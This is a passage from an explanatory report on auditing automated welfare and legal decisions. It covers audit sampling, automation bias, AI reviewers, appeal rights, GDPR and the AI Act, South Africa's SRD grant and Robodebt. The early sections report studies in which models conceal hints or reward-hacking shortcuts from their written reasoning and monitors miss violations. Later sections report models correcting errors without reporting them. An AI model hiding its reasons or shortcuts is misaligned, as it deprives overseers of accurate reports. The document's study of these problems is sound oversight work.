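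Another method is to plant a hint and see whether the model admits using it. In an April 2025 study by Anthropic, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Those figures may exaggerate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures classified as faithful more than half of the explanations that the hint test had counted as unfaithful. In an audit, however, an unmentioned influence matters even if it shaped the written steps. If Ruth's nationality changed the result, the reviewer needs an explanation that mentions it explicitly.

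Training can make a model's stated reasons less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent during training, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

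Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, even though the model seemed to be improving if one looked only at its reasoning. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably made it stop mentioning them. The run with the pressure didn't contribute to any released model, and the finding may not carry over to legal decisions. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising such thoughts leads models to hide their intentions. If a benefits office trains its model never to mention nationality, the model may make the same decisions as before and just leave nationality out of its explanations.

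Training may make models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, taught a model to acknowledge hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", then rewarded it for following other hints to wrong answers. Afterward, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that hadn't been taught to acknowledge hints. The researchers had planted the hints, so they knew what the model should acknowledge. An office doesn't know in advance which details will improperly influence its software, and the result may not carry over to those details.

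Even informative reasoning can mislead a human or automated reviewer. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's activity records for violations. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, and reading the reasoning helped in other experiments. Still, a reviewer would be wise to form a view of Ruth's case from the file before reading the model's argument.

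Written reasons are therefore better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. If the model writes that Ruth's fourteen days began when the office posted the letter, the reviewer has found a legal mistake to investigate. If the reasoning is faultless, the reviewer can still test whether it decided the case. For example, if the model writes that it stopped the payment because Ruth gave no notice, the reviewer can add a phone call in which she gives notice to a copy of the file, then run the model on that copy several times. If the model keeps stopping the payment and giving new reasons, the lack of notice probably wasn't what decided the case.

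## Reviewing decisions after they are made

Someone has to read a system's records to find its errors. A benefits office that makes 50,000 decisions a year can't reread every file, but it can judge a random set of decisions again, called an audit sample, to estimate how often the system errs. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the reviewers judge. Recent experiments have tested people, language models and the two together as reviewers.

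### Drawing and marking an audit sample

The auditor lists every decision from the period, including those that excused the claimant, and uses a random-number generator to choose from the list. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that state and federal quality teams in the United States similarly review a random set of unemployment eligibility decisions every quarter, checking whether each applies the law correctly and is adequately reasoned.

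A simple random sample may contain few of the decisions that matter most. If the office stops the payment in 5% of cases, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 stopped payments. The auditor can instead draw 150 stopped payments and 150 other decisions, as long as the overall error rate weights each group by its share of all decisions. Suppose the reviewers find 12 errors among the stopped payments (8%) and three among the others (2%). The overall error rate is then about 2.3% (0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2%), whereas dividing the 15 errors by 300 files would wrongly give 5%.

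Reviewers, like the people who write an answer key, must not see the software's answer, so someone first removes its decision, its reasons and any official's comments from their copies. A reviewer who already knows that Ruth lost four weeks' money may ask only whether that decision was defensible, and could miss an error because many wrong decisions are defensible.

Reviewers who see only the file will repeat its mistakes. For perhaps one in ten of the sampled files, the auditor should therefore check the facts against an outside source, for example by consulting a building's entry log or calling the claimant.

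A second reviewer marks the same files independently, a third settles disagreements, and the office calculates kappa for the first two.

Reviewers should count serious and minor errors separately, using definitions fixed in advance. The office might call an error serious if it changed how much money someone received, and minor if it didn't. A combined error rate of 10% could mean that one claimant in ten lost money or that one letter in ten cited the wrong paragraph of the statute.

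### What a sample can miss

If the reviewers find no errors in 300 files, the true error rate could still be about 1%. When 1% of all decisions are wrong, each randomly chosen file has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 are right is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An auditor who checks a random sample of 300 decisions and finds no errors can rule out error rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. If the true rate were 1%, about one such sample in twenty would still contain no errors. Dividing three by the number of files checked gives nearly the same limit. For an office that makes 50,000 decisions a year, a 1% error rate means 500 wrong decisions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 files without finding an error.

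A random sample is also a poor way to discover a rare systematic error. If the program's mistake about the fourteen days affects one case in 500, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no such case. Comparing the program's deadlines with the statute is a better way to find it.

Reviewers overlook errors too, and two independent reviews make it possible to estimate how many. Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36 (30 + 24 − 18). B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all errors, then B's 24 are 60% of the total:

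total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

This leaves four errors that both reviewers missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The method assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, so that B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. Suppose neither reviewer opens the notes field, where another 20 files contain a valid excuse. Their lists and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the true total is 60. The estimate is also too low when some errors are obvious and others subtle, because both reviewers find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones. Treating the 40 as a minimum is usually safer.

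### The Los Angeles default judgments

Worledge and colleagues audited decisions that people had made without software on requests for default judgment. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's own review is often the only check on the creditor's claim. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. In that time they have to verify over a dozen requirements, and the files in the audit averaged about 55 pages.

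The audit covered 188 cases filed in 2023 and 2024 by debt buyers, which are companies that buy unpaid debts and keep what they collect. The court had granted a default judgment in every case. The law students who marked the cases spent an average of 14 minutes on each file.

| What the error should have led to | Share of judgments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 4% | The creditor sued after the four-year limit |
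| A smaller sum | 10% | The creditor requested more than the original complaint had claimed |
| An amended complaint before any judgment | 32% | No evidence supported the debtor's last known address |

The 4% is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be roughly 2% to 8%. If that range held for 30,000 requests a year, between 600 and 2,400 people would lose a case that the court should have rejected. This extrapolation is loose because debt buyers may keep worse records than the original lenders.

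Every case in the audit ended in a judgment, so the audit couldn't measure how often the court wrongly refuses one. Wrongful refusals are probably rare, though. The researchers chose about half the cases because a creditor had requested a default judgment, whether or not the court granted it. The court had granted every one of these requests, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. Anyone considering software for this work should compare its errors with those the court already makes.

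### Reviewing with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues also built an assistant for the court's reviewers, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant searches the file, extracts relevant quotations and tables, and checks that they appear there. It then recommends an answer and cites the evidence so the reviewer can open the page and check it.

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students got the assistant. Those who had it were more accurate, by an average of 5.3 percentage points per requirement, and took 26% less time. The assistant helped most when students had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. For example, students with the assistant were right 95% of the time about whether sworn evidence supported the amount of the debt,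 compared with 86% for those without it.

There is less evidence about the most serious defects. Each group completed 204 reviews, 11 of which involved a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students without the assistant caught eight of the 11, and students with it caught nine. The assistant seems to have helped more with defects that should have reduced the sum, where students without it caught 11 of 18 and students with it caught 17.

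The students usually noticed when the assistant was wrong, but across the requirements they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Overall, the correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the wrong ones reduced it. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that may be due to chance. On the seventh, whether the requested sum matched the complaint, the assistant alone scored 93% and students using it scored 91%.

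The unaided students also rejected more bad cases than the court had. They had more than twice as much time and used an explicit checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure. A checklist and a few more minutes per case might therefore prevent some bad judgments without any AI.

A trial in Colorado also shows why tests of an AI tool should include a comparison group working without it. Magesh and colleagues tested a language model that suggests what an unemployment office should ask a claimant or employer and drafts the questions. Quality staff assessed the results on real past claims. The AI's questions were substantially better than those in the historical records, and the officials liked the tool. But officials who worked without it in the same test did just as well and took no longer, so a comparison with past practice alone would have made the tool look like a success.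 The strongest commercial models couldn't be used because the model had to run inside the agency's secure computer system, and a better model might have helped more. The tool may also have made different officials' work more alike.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. It can make human approval worthless as a safeguard, because an official who approves whatever the software recommends will also approve its mistakes, such as Ruth's penalty. To measure the bias, researchers have to include cases where they know the machine is wrong.

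Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI advice with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. One group worked without AI, another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

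When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of people who saw arguments for and against each option, even though the wrong provision had the stronger arguments. Seeing the arguments helped most when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. It helped much less when the suggestion was legally irrelevant, because people who saw only that suggestion often rejected it anyway.

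Showing both sides had drawbacks. When the AI was right, 82% of people who saw both sides chose correctly, compared with 87% of those who saw a single suggestion, although this difference may be due to chance. The median time per decision was also longer, at 236 seconds compared with 204. Accuracy with both sides shown was 28 points higher when the AI was wrong and 4.7 points lower when it was right. If these figures are taken at face value, showing both sides produces more right answers overall when the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases.

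The more accurate group did not explain its choices any better. It also did not recommend milder action when the AI had suggested too broad an offence. In those cases, 92% of the group chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of the single-suggestion group, though this difference may also be due to chance. A format that helps benefits officials identify the right legal ground may therefore not help them choose a proportionate penalty.

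Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found that many of those reporting the bias used online crowd workers, who had little reason to check the advice. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no automation bias used such experts.

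*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, found no sign that judges rely too heavily on software that scores a defendant's risk. In one study it discusses, the scores' influence fell over time. However, the scores had at most a very modest effect on decisions, and a judge who avoids being misled by a score by ignoring it also gets no benefit from it.

Child protection workers seem to have made better use of their software. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which workers saw an algorithm's prediction when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without simply following the predictions, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

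The largest trial with judges so far measured the quality of decisions only indirectly. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in its use, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. In a district where a typical share of judges had both the assistant and training in its use, courts resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But an appeal rate reflects only the errors that someone notices and contests, and in Los Angeles hardly any defendants responded. Training in the assistant's use led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. This probably lowers the risk of automation bias, although the trial didn't measure that bias.

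An office can measure the bias among its own staff by giving one group of officials copies of closed files, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and having a second group decide the same files without any recommendation. If 60% of the first group and 90% of the second decide correctly on the files with wrong recommendations, those recommendations are causing errors in about three of every ten decisions.

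### Language models that look for errors

A language model can read every file, which would be impractical for a team of experts. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models find mistakes in legal decisions, using altered versions of real Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers substituted a similar but wrong charge, left out a charge, or changed a prison term or fine so that it no longer fitted the law or the facts. They then asked 14 models whether each judgment contained an error, what type it was, and how to correct it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

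| Model | Deciding whether there is an error | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Max-preview-Thinking | 92% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 89% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 88% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 79% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 72% | 58% |
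| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 56% |
| Farui-Plus | 48% | 53% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26% | 31% |

The two models built for law, Farui-Plus and LawLLM-7B, came last. The models had particular trouble with fines that depend on the sum involved in the crime, and with supplying a charge that the judgment had left out. Li and colleagues tried adding the text of the relevant statutes to the file for one model, Qwen3-Max, but it didn't help.

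Even 92% accuracy would produce many false alarms in a court where serious errors are rare. The average of Qwen3-Max's accuracy on sound judgments and its accuracy on faulty ones was 90%. If it were 90% accurate on each kind, and 40 of a court's 1,000 judgments had a serious defect, it would flag 36 of those 40 but also 96 of the 960 sound ones. Only 27% of its flags would be right, so a person would have to check every flag.

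Li and colleagues also gave 150 of the judgments to human annotators and concluded that people did substantially better than models. People's advantage is clear for corrections, where they scored 70 and Qwen3-Max scored 54. For detection, people scored 49.5 and the model 48.5 on a scale that averages performance on sound and faulty judgments. These scores are oddly low, given how well both did at naming the type of error. The likely explanation is that all 150 judgments contained errors, which would limit the score to 50. In that case, people caught about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%, a much smaller gap than for corrections. Real errors may also be subtler than a fine deliberately moved outside the legal range.

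### Correcting an error without mentioning it

A reviewer may avoid an error without telling anyone about it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models acted as judges in 120 United States Supreme Court cases. The researchers inserted into one side's arguments a false statement about the history of the case, such as what the lower court decided, but left the record correct. The models were Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GLM-5.3 (standard and Flash) and GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna).

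The models repeated a lawyer's false statement as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). But with ordinary instructions, only 9% of rulings identified the error. Most of the others gave the correct fact without mentioning that the lawyer had misstated it. When the instructions listed a judge's duties, including checking arguments against the record, 25% of rulings identified the error. Claude Opus 5 rose from 53% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1% to 28%, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5 stayed near zero.

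A model can decide one case properly by correcting an error without reporting it, but an audit also has to find out where errors come from. If a model works out from the entry log that Ruth attended and only recommends paying her, nobody learns that the adviser ticked the wrong line, and the next person on the list may lose money. The office should therefore require a reviewing model to list every conflict it finds between documents, including those that don't affect its recommendation.

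The 2.9% figure is uncertain because a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sorted the rulings. Human annotators confirmed only five of the 15 rulings in their sample that the model had classified as repeating the error, which suggests a lower rate, but one annotator's own readings imply a rate of 13%. The judging models may also have remembered these well-known cases instead of checking the record, whereas they could not have remembered Ruth's file.

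### Fluent answers that a model overrates

Weak reasoning is harder to identify than the specific, checkable errors in a planted-error test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in the same case. The official examiners marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

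| Model that wrote the judgment | Human examiners | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 out of 100 | 88 out of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 out of 100 | 90 out of 100 |
| Bielik-11B-v2.6 | 8 out of 100 | 85 out of 100 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three candidates that the human examiners failed. GPT-4o and the human examiners mostly agreed about language, but for the use of legal provisions, the human examiners gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. The judgments cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist, but they were written well enough that the human examiners also found them convincing at first.

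This experiment used only three answers to one case and a 2024 model as the marker, so it can't establish how newer models would mark. It does show that a model can be far too generous even when it has a correct answer key. *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder form of the same tendency in small models that marked mathematics and general reasoning. For the three best markers (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B), about 60–65% of mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct.

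*AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts check a language model's marking of 50 appeal judgments, and describes the agreement as robust. But kappa for the predicted outcome was 0.45, which is usually considered only moderate. For the other qualities, the study reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.77, which measure whether the model and the experts ranked the judgments similarly. A model that marked every judgment too high by the same amount could still rank them perfectly, so an office should also compare the actual marks.

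### Who should review what

A second reviewer helps only by finding errors that the first one missed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors escape both. If they miss the same errors, 20% escape both and the second review adds nothing. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, and two models may miss mostly the same errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which an automated judge called Jev was confident but wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of 83 such cases, the middle verdict of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer, so a vote among the three would have corrected at most one error. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the key, since four systems rejected it, and cases chosen because one system failed are likely to be hard for others.

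A reviewer who sees the first recommendation is even less likely to add anything. In another experiment by Xie and colleagues, one AI agent recommended whether to accept a scientific paper, and a second agent running on the same model made the final decision. The second agent had the paper and all the reviews, but it agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. About half of those decisions followed a majority of vague reviews and went against the conference's actual decision. When the researchers told the second agent to decide independently, it still agreed in 891 of 939 cases, although both agents followed the vague majority less often.

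Language models are most useful for checking requirements that someone can verify on a cited page, such as dates, sums and missing documents. A model can check every file for these, and an official can check what it flags. Experts should decide whether a penalty is proportionate and whether the file omits something important, because the evidence that models can do this is weakest. Decisions that could leave someone without income justify both kinds of review, and the expert should reach a decision before seeing the model's.

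Experts also need to mark a random sample of the files that the model did not flag. If they see only the flagged files, they can find the model's false alarms but not the errors it missed.

The reviewers should differ in the information they have as well as in who they are. Three models from different companies will probably all accept a false record of absence if they read the same file, but an official who telephones Ruth can learn that she was there.

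## Appeals and complaints by the people affected

Ruth knows things that aren't in her file, such as that she attended the appointment or that her son was in hospital that morning. An appeal lets her tell someone who can change the decision. Appeals can therefore reveal false records that tests, proofs and most audits miss, but only if the people affected find out about the decision and can challenge it.

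### What an appeal needs to find an error

The office first has to tell Ruth that it has stopped her payment and that she can appeal. If the letter goes to an old address, she may not learn of the decision until she can't pay her rent, after the deadline to appeal has passed. A person's failure to respond is weak evidence that a decision was right, since only 6% of the Los Angeles debt defendants responded.

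The letter must also give a reason specific enough to dispute. Ruth can't check "You did not meet your obligations", but if the letter says "We received your explanation on 17 March, after the deadline of 15 March", she can compare the date with the statute. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the main reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. A benefits office could test its letters by asking whether a claimant who knows the facts could tell which fact or rule to challenge.

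Ruth needs time to get a letter from the hospital and money to live on while she waits. If the office stops her payment at once and takes six months to hear the appeal, she could lose her home before she wins. Paying her until the appeal is decided may encourage some hopeless appeals, but the office can recover the money more easily than Ruth can get her tenancy back.

An appeal must allow evidence that wasn't in the original file, or it will repeat the file's mistakes. Claimants often leave out a decisive fact because nobody told them it mattered.

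Finally, whoever hears the appeal must have the power to restore the payment and to question the office's rules. An appeals officer who has to follow the office's instructions on deadlines will count from the day of posting, as the software did, and dismiss Ruth's appeal.

Failures compound across the stages. If each of these five conditions fails for one in five wrongly treated claimants, and the failures are unrelated, only about a third of all wrongly treated claimants will meet all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

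### Why reversal rates do not measure error rates

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions to cut or stop a payment, and 1,000 of them are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly treated appeal, and 1% of the other 9,000 do, there will be 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. A tribunal that never makes a mistake will reverse 50 of the 140 decisions appealed, or 36%, although the office's error rate is 10%. The other 950 errors will stand because nobody appealed against them.

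A better office can have a higher reversal rate. Suppose a second office makes only 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and explains its decisions so clearly that 20% of the people affected by an error appeal. As before, 1% of the others also appeal. Its tribunal then hears 100 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones, and reverses 51% of the decisions appealed. A minister who ranked the offices by reversal rate would penalize the second office, even though it makes half as many errors as the first and corrects twice as many.

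The reversal rate doesn't show how good the tribunal is either. If the first office's tribunal allowed only 80% of the justified appeals and 10% of the others, it would reverse 40 + 9 = 49 decisions, or 35% of those appealed, which is almost the same rate as for the perfect tribunal.

An auditor could work back from appeals to errors with one more number, which is how many times likelier wrongly treated people are to appeal. In the first office it is five:

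wrong decisions / right decisions = (50 / 90) / 5 = 1 / 9

This gives the correct result, 1,000 wrong decisions and 9,000 right ones. But the auditor would need a random audit sample to learn that the number is five, and would already know the error rate from that sample. The calculation also assumes that the tribunal makes no mistakes.

Appeals are more useful for discovering what kinds of error exist. They can also reveal a rare systematic error that a random sample misses. If the miscounted deadline affects 100 people a year and 5% of them appeal, the office will get five appeals describing the same fault. Telephone complaints can provide further evidence of the pattern if someone records what each one was about and reads the records together.

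### What European law provides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Stopping Ruth's benefit would clearly have such an effect. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

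Benefits offices normally act under a law that authorises their decisions, so the minimum list doesn't automatically protect Ruth. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to safeguard her rights, but Article 22 leaves the choice of measures to the legislature.

An office can also argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an official approves every penalty, so the decision isn't "solely" automated. European regulators don't accept token approval as human involvement. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, Article 22 may still apply if the official nearly always follows the software, but Ruth would have trouble finding out whether that was the case.

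Article 22 also contains no express right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions one only in a recital, part of its non-binding introduction, although a separate article entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Article 22 also does not set a deadline for answering Ruth, or require that her payment continue or that her case go to an independent body.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. But it doesn't provide a new hearing or restore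 a lost payment.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This duty concerns design, so Ruth can't use it to demand that a person reconsider her case.

The Act classifies AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits as high-risk, but most of the rules for such systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this group, which also includes systems used in employment and education. High-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's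 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the Act's core obligations as unchanged.

The new timetable postpones Article 14 but not Article 86, which on its face has applied since August 2026. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the classification rules are among those postponed, so it may be of little use before December 2027. If a system is already in service by then, a public authority has until 2 August 2030 to bring it into line, unless its design changes significantly. A benefits office that installs its software in November 2027 might therefore owe Ruth no explanation under the Act for almost three years.

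The Act will probably never cover some software, such as the program that miscounted Ruth's deadline, because its definition of AI isn't meant to include programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR doesn't exclude such programs.

The July 2026 amendments did not change the GDPR, although the European Commission had separately proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

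### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$23. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who gets it by automatically checking government databases and applicants' bank accounts.

In the bank check, the software rejected any applicant whose deposits in a month came to more than R624, whatever the money was for. In Daily Maverick, two staff members of a legal centre involved in the litigation describe a typical problem in which an unemployed person collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral and the system counts them as the person's own money. The databases caused other errors because they still listed people as receiving unemployment insurance or student aid after the payments had stopped.

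A rejected applicant had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, but could appeal only online and could not submit any evidence that was not in the original application. The person with the funeral money therefore couldn't send in the undertaker's bill to supply the missing fact.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, decided on 23 January 2025, High Court judge Twala (2025) declared the bank and database checks unconstitutional in the form set out in the regulations. He held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes a one-off gift. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He allowed applicants to submit new evidence on appeal by deleting the word "not" from the rule that they "may not" do so. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

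The order opened SASSA's offices to new applications, but it didn't change the separate rule that people must lodge appeals online. Someone without internet access could apply in person and then have no practical way to dispute a refusal. The groups that brought the case estimate that the online-only system shuts out about 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*.

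The same groups argued that the databases wrongly exclude 33% of people and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A 1% success rate could mean that nearly every rejection was right, or that the tribunal saw the same faulty data as the software. The ban on new evidence makes the second explanation much more plausible.

The evidence for the error rate is also indirect. Twala records a similar estimate, that 35% of eligible people (4.5 million of 13 million) were wrongly rejected. Researchers at the University of Cape Town inferred it in 2021 from how often people change jobs and the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old. Nobody had investigated a random sample of rejections. The estimate also predates the 2022 rules that the court examined.

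The fall in the number of recipients, which a legal scholar's article on allAfrica attributes to the new digital process, is even weaker evidence about the software. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Many people lost the grant because the rule had changed, whether or not the software applied it correctly.

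The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's main arguments. SASSA's lawyer warned that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system and SASSA repeats the checks every month. The Treasury's lawyer argued that any large benefit needs safeguards against fraud and waste, and that some compromises are unavoidable. He added that people who can't apply alone can use kiosks at SASSA offices, call centres and outreach programmes. The Treasury estimated that the wider grant the applicants want would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year.

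The argument about scale is serious. If only 2% of 15 million people asked an official to review a deposit each month, SASSA would have 300,000 monthly cases. But this is mainly a reason to keep the first check automatic and let people explain a deposit before the software rejects them. The cost estimate is less relevant to appeals, because it depends on how much the government raises the grant and the income limit. The applicants' lawyer replied that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change who qualifies.

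SASSA's lawyer also accepted that outdated databases wrongly exclude people, but said that they can appeal and have their information corrected. This justifies an imperfect first check only if the correction is accepted on appeal. The judges reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November 2026, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the social development department was waiting for the ruling before finalising its policy on a replacement.

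### Robodebt

An appeal can also find an error but correct it for only one of the people affected. This happened in Australia under Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, in which the government claimed that hundreds of thousands of people owed money for overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023.

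Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme used annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual total is $13,000, so the average is $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software then calculates a debt as if the student had hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. To disprove such a debt, people often had to find payslips that were several years old.

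In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside one of these debts. He held that an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the government had to prove the debt. Carney and other members reached the same conclusion in further cases.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, accepted each of these losses and kept using averaging. It could have appealed Carney's rulings to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions, but it didn't. First-tier decisions in welfare cases were private, so other people with the same kind of debt, and their lawyers, had little chance of learning that the tribunal had rejected averaging.

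Complaints didn't stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017 but did not resolve whether averaging was lawful, and the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the investigation. The department responsible for welfare policy had known of the problem from the beginning, because its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. That month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, based on averaging, was invalid. A ruling in that court was public and much harder to treat as applying to only one person.

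The tribunal did well by the conditions set out for Ruth's appeal. It heard new evidence, questioned the rule and had the power to cancel the debt. But the department had no duty to check whether the reason for one reversal applied to its other cases. The Royal Commission recommended that the agencies set up a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues. It also recommended publishing first-tier welfare decisions that reach important conclusions of law.

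## Correcting the decision, the affected group and the rule

Suppose a tribunal restores Ruth's payment because the program counted her fourteen days from posting. The benefits office now has a confirmed error, and its program will repeat it tomorrow. The office should work in this order:

1. Stop further harm, by pausing every penalty that depends on the deadline.
2. Reverse the known decision and pay Ruth what she missed.
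3. Search for everyone affected by the same cause, and reverse those decisions too.
4. Repair the specification, the rule or the model.
5. Rerun old cases through the repaired version to see which decisions change.
6. Restart on a small scale, and expand only after people have checked the new decisions.

The office can pause the penalties and pay Ruth before it has fully diagnosed the fault, and if it waits, it will penalise more people. Before repairing the program, it should save a copy of the faulty version, because investigators may need to reproduce the mistakes to find out who they affected.

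The search for affected people should follow the cause of the error. If the office's letters also stated the wrong deadline, some claimants will have thought they were too late and given up. Their files contain no reply, so applying the correct deadline to them changes nothing. To find these people, the office has to write to everyone who received the wrong date and ask for their reasons now.

### Child benefit in Britain

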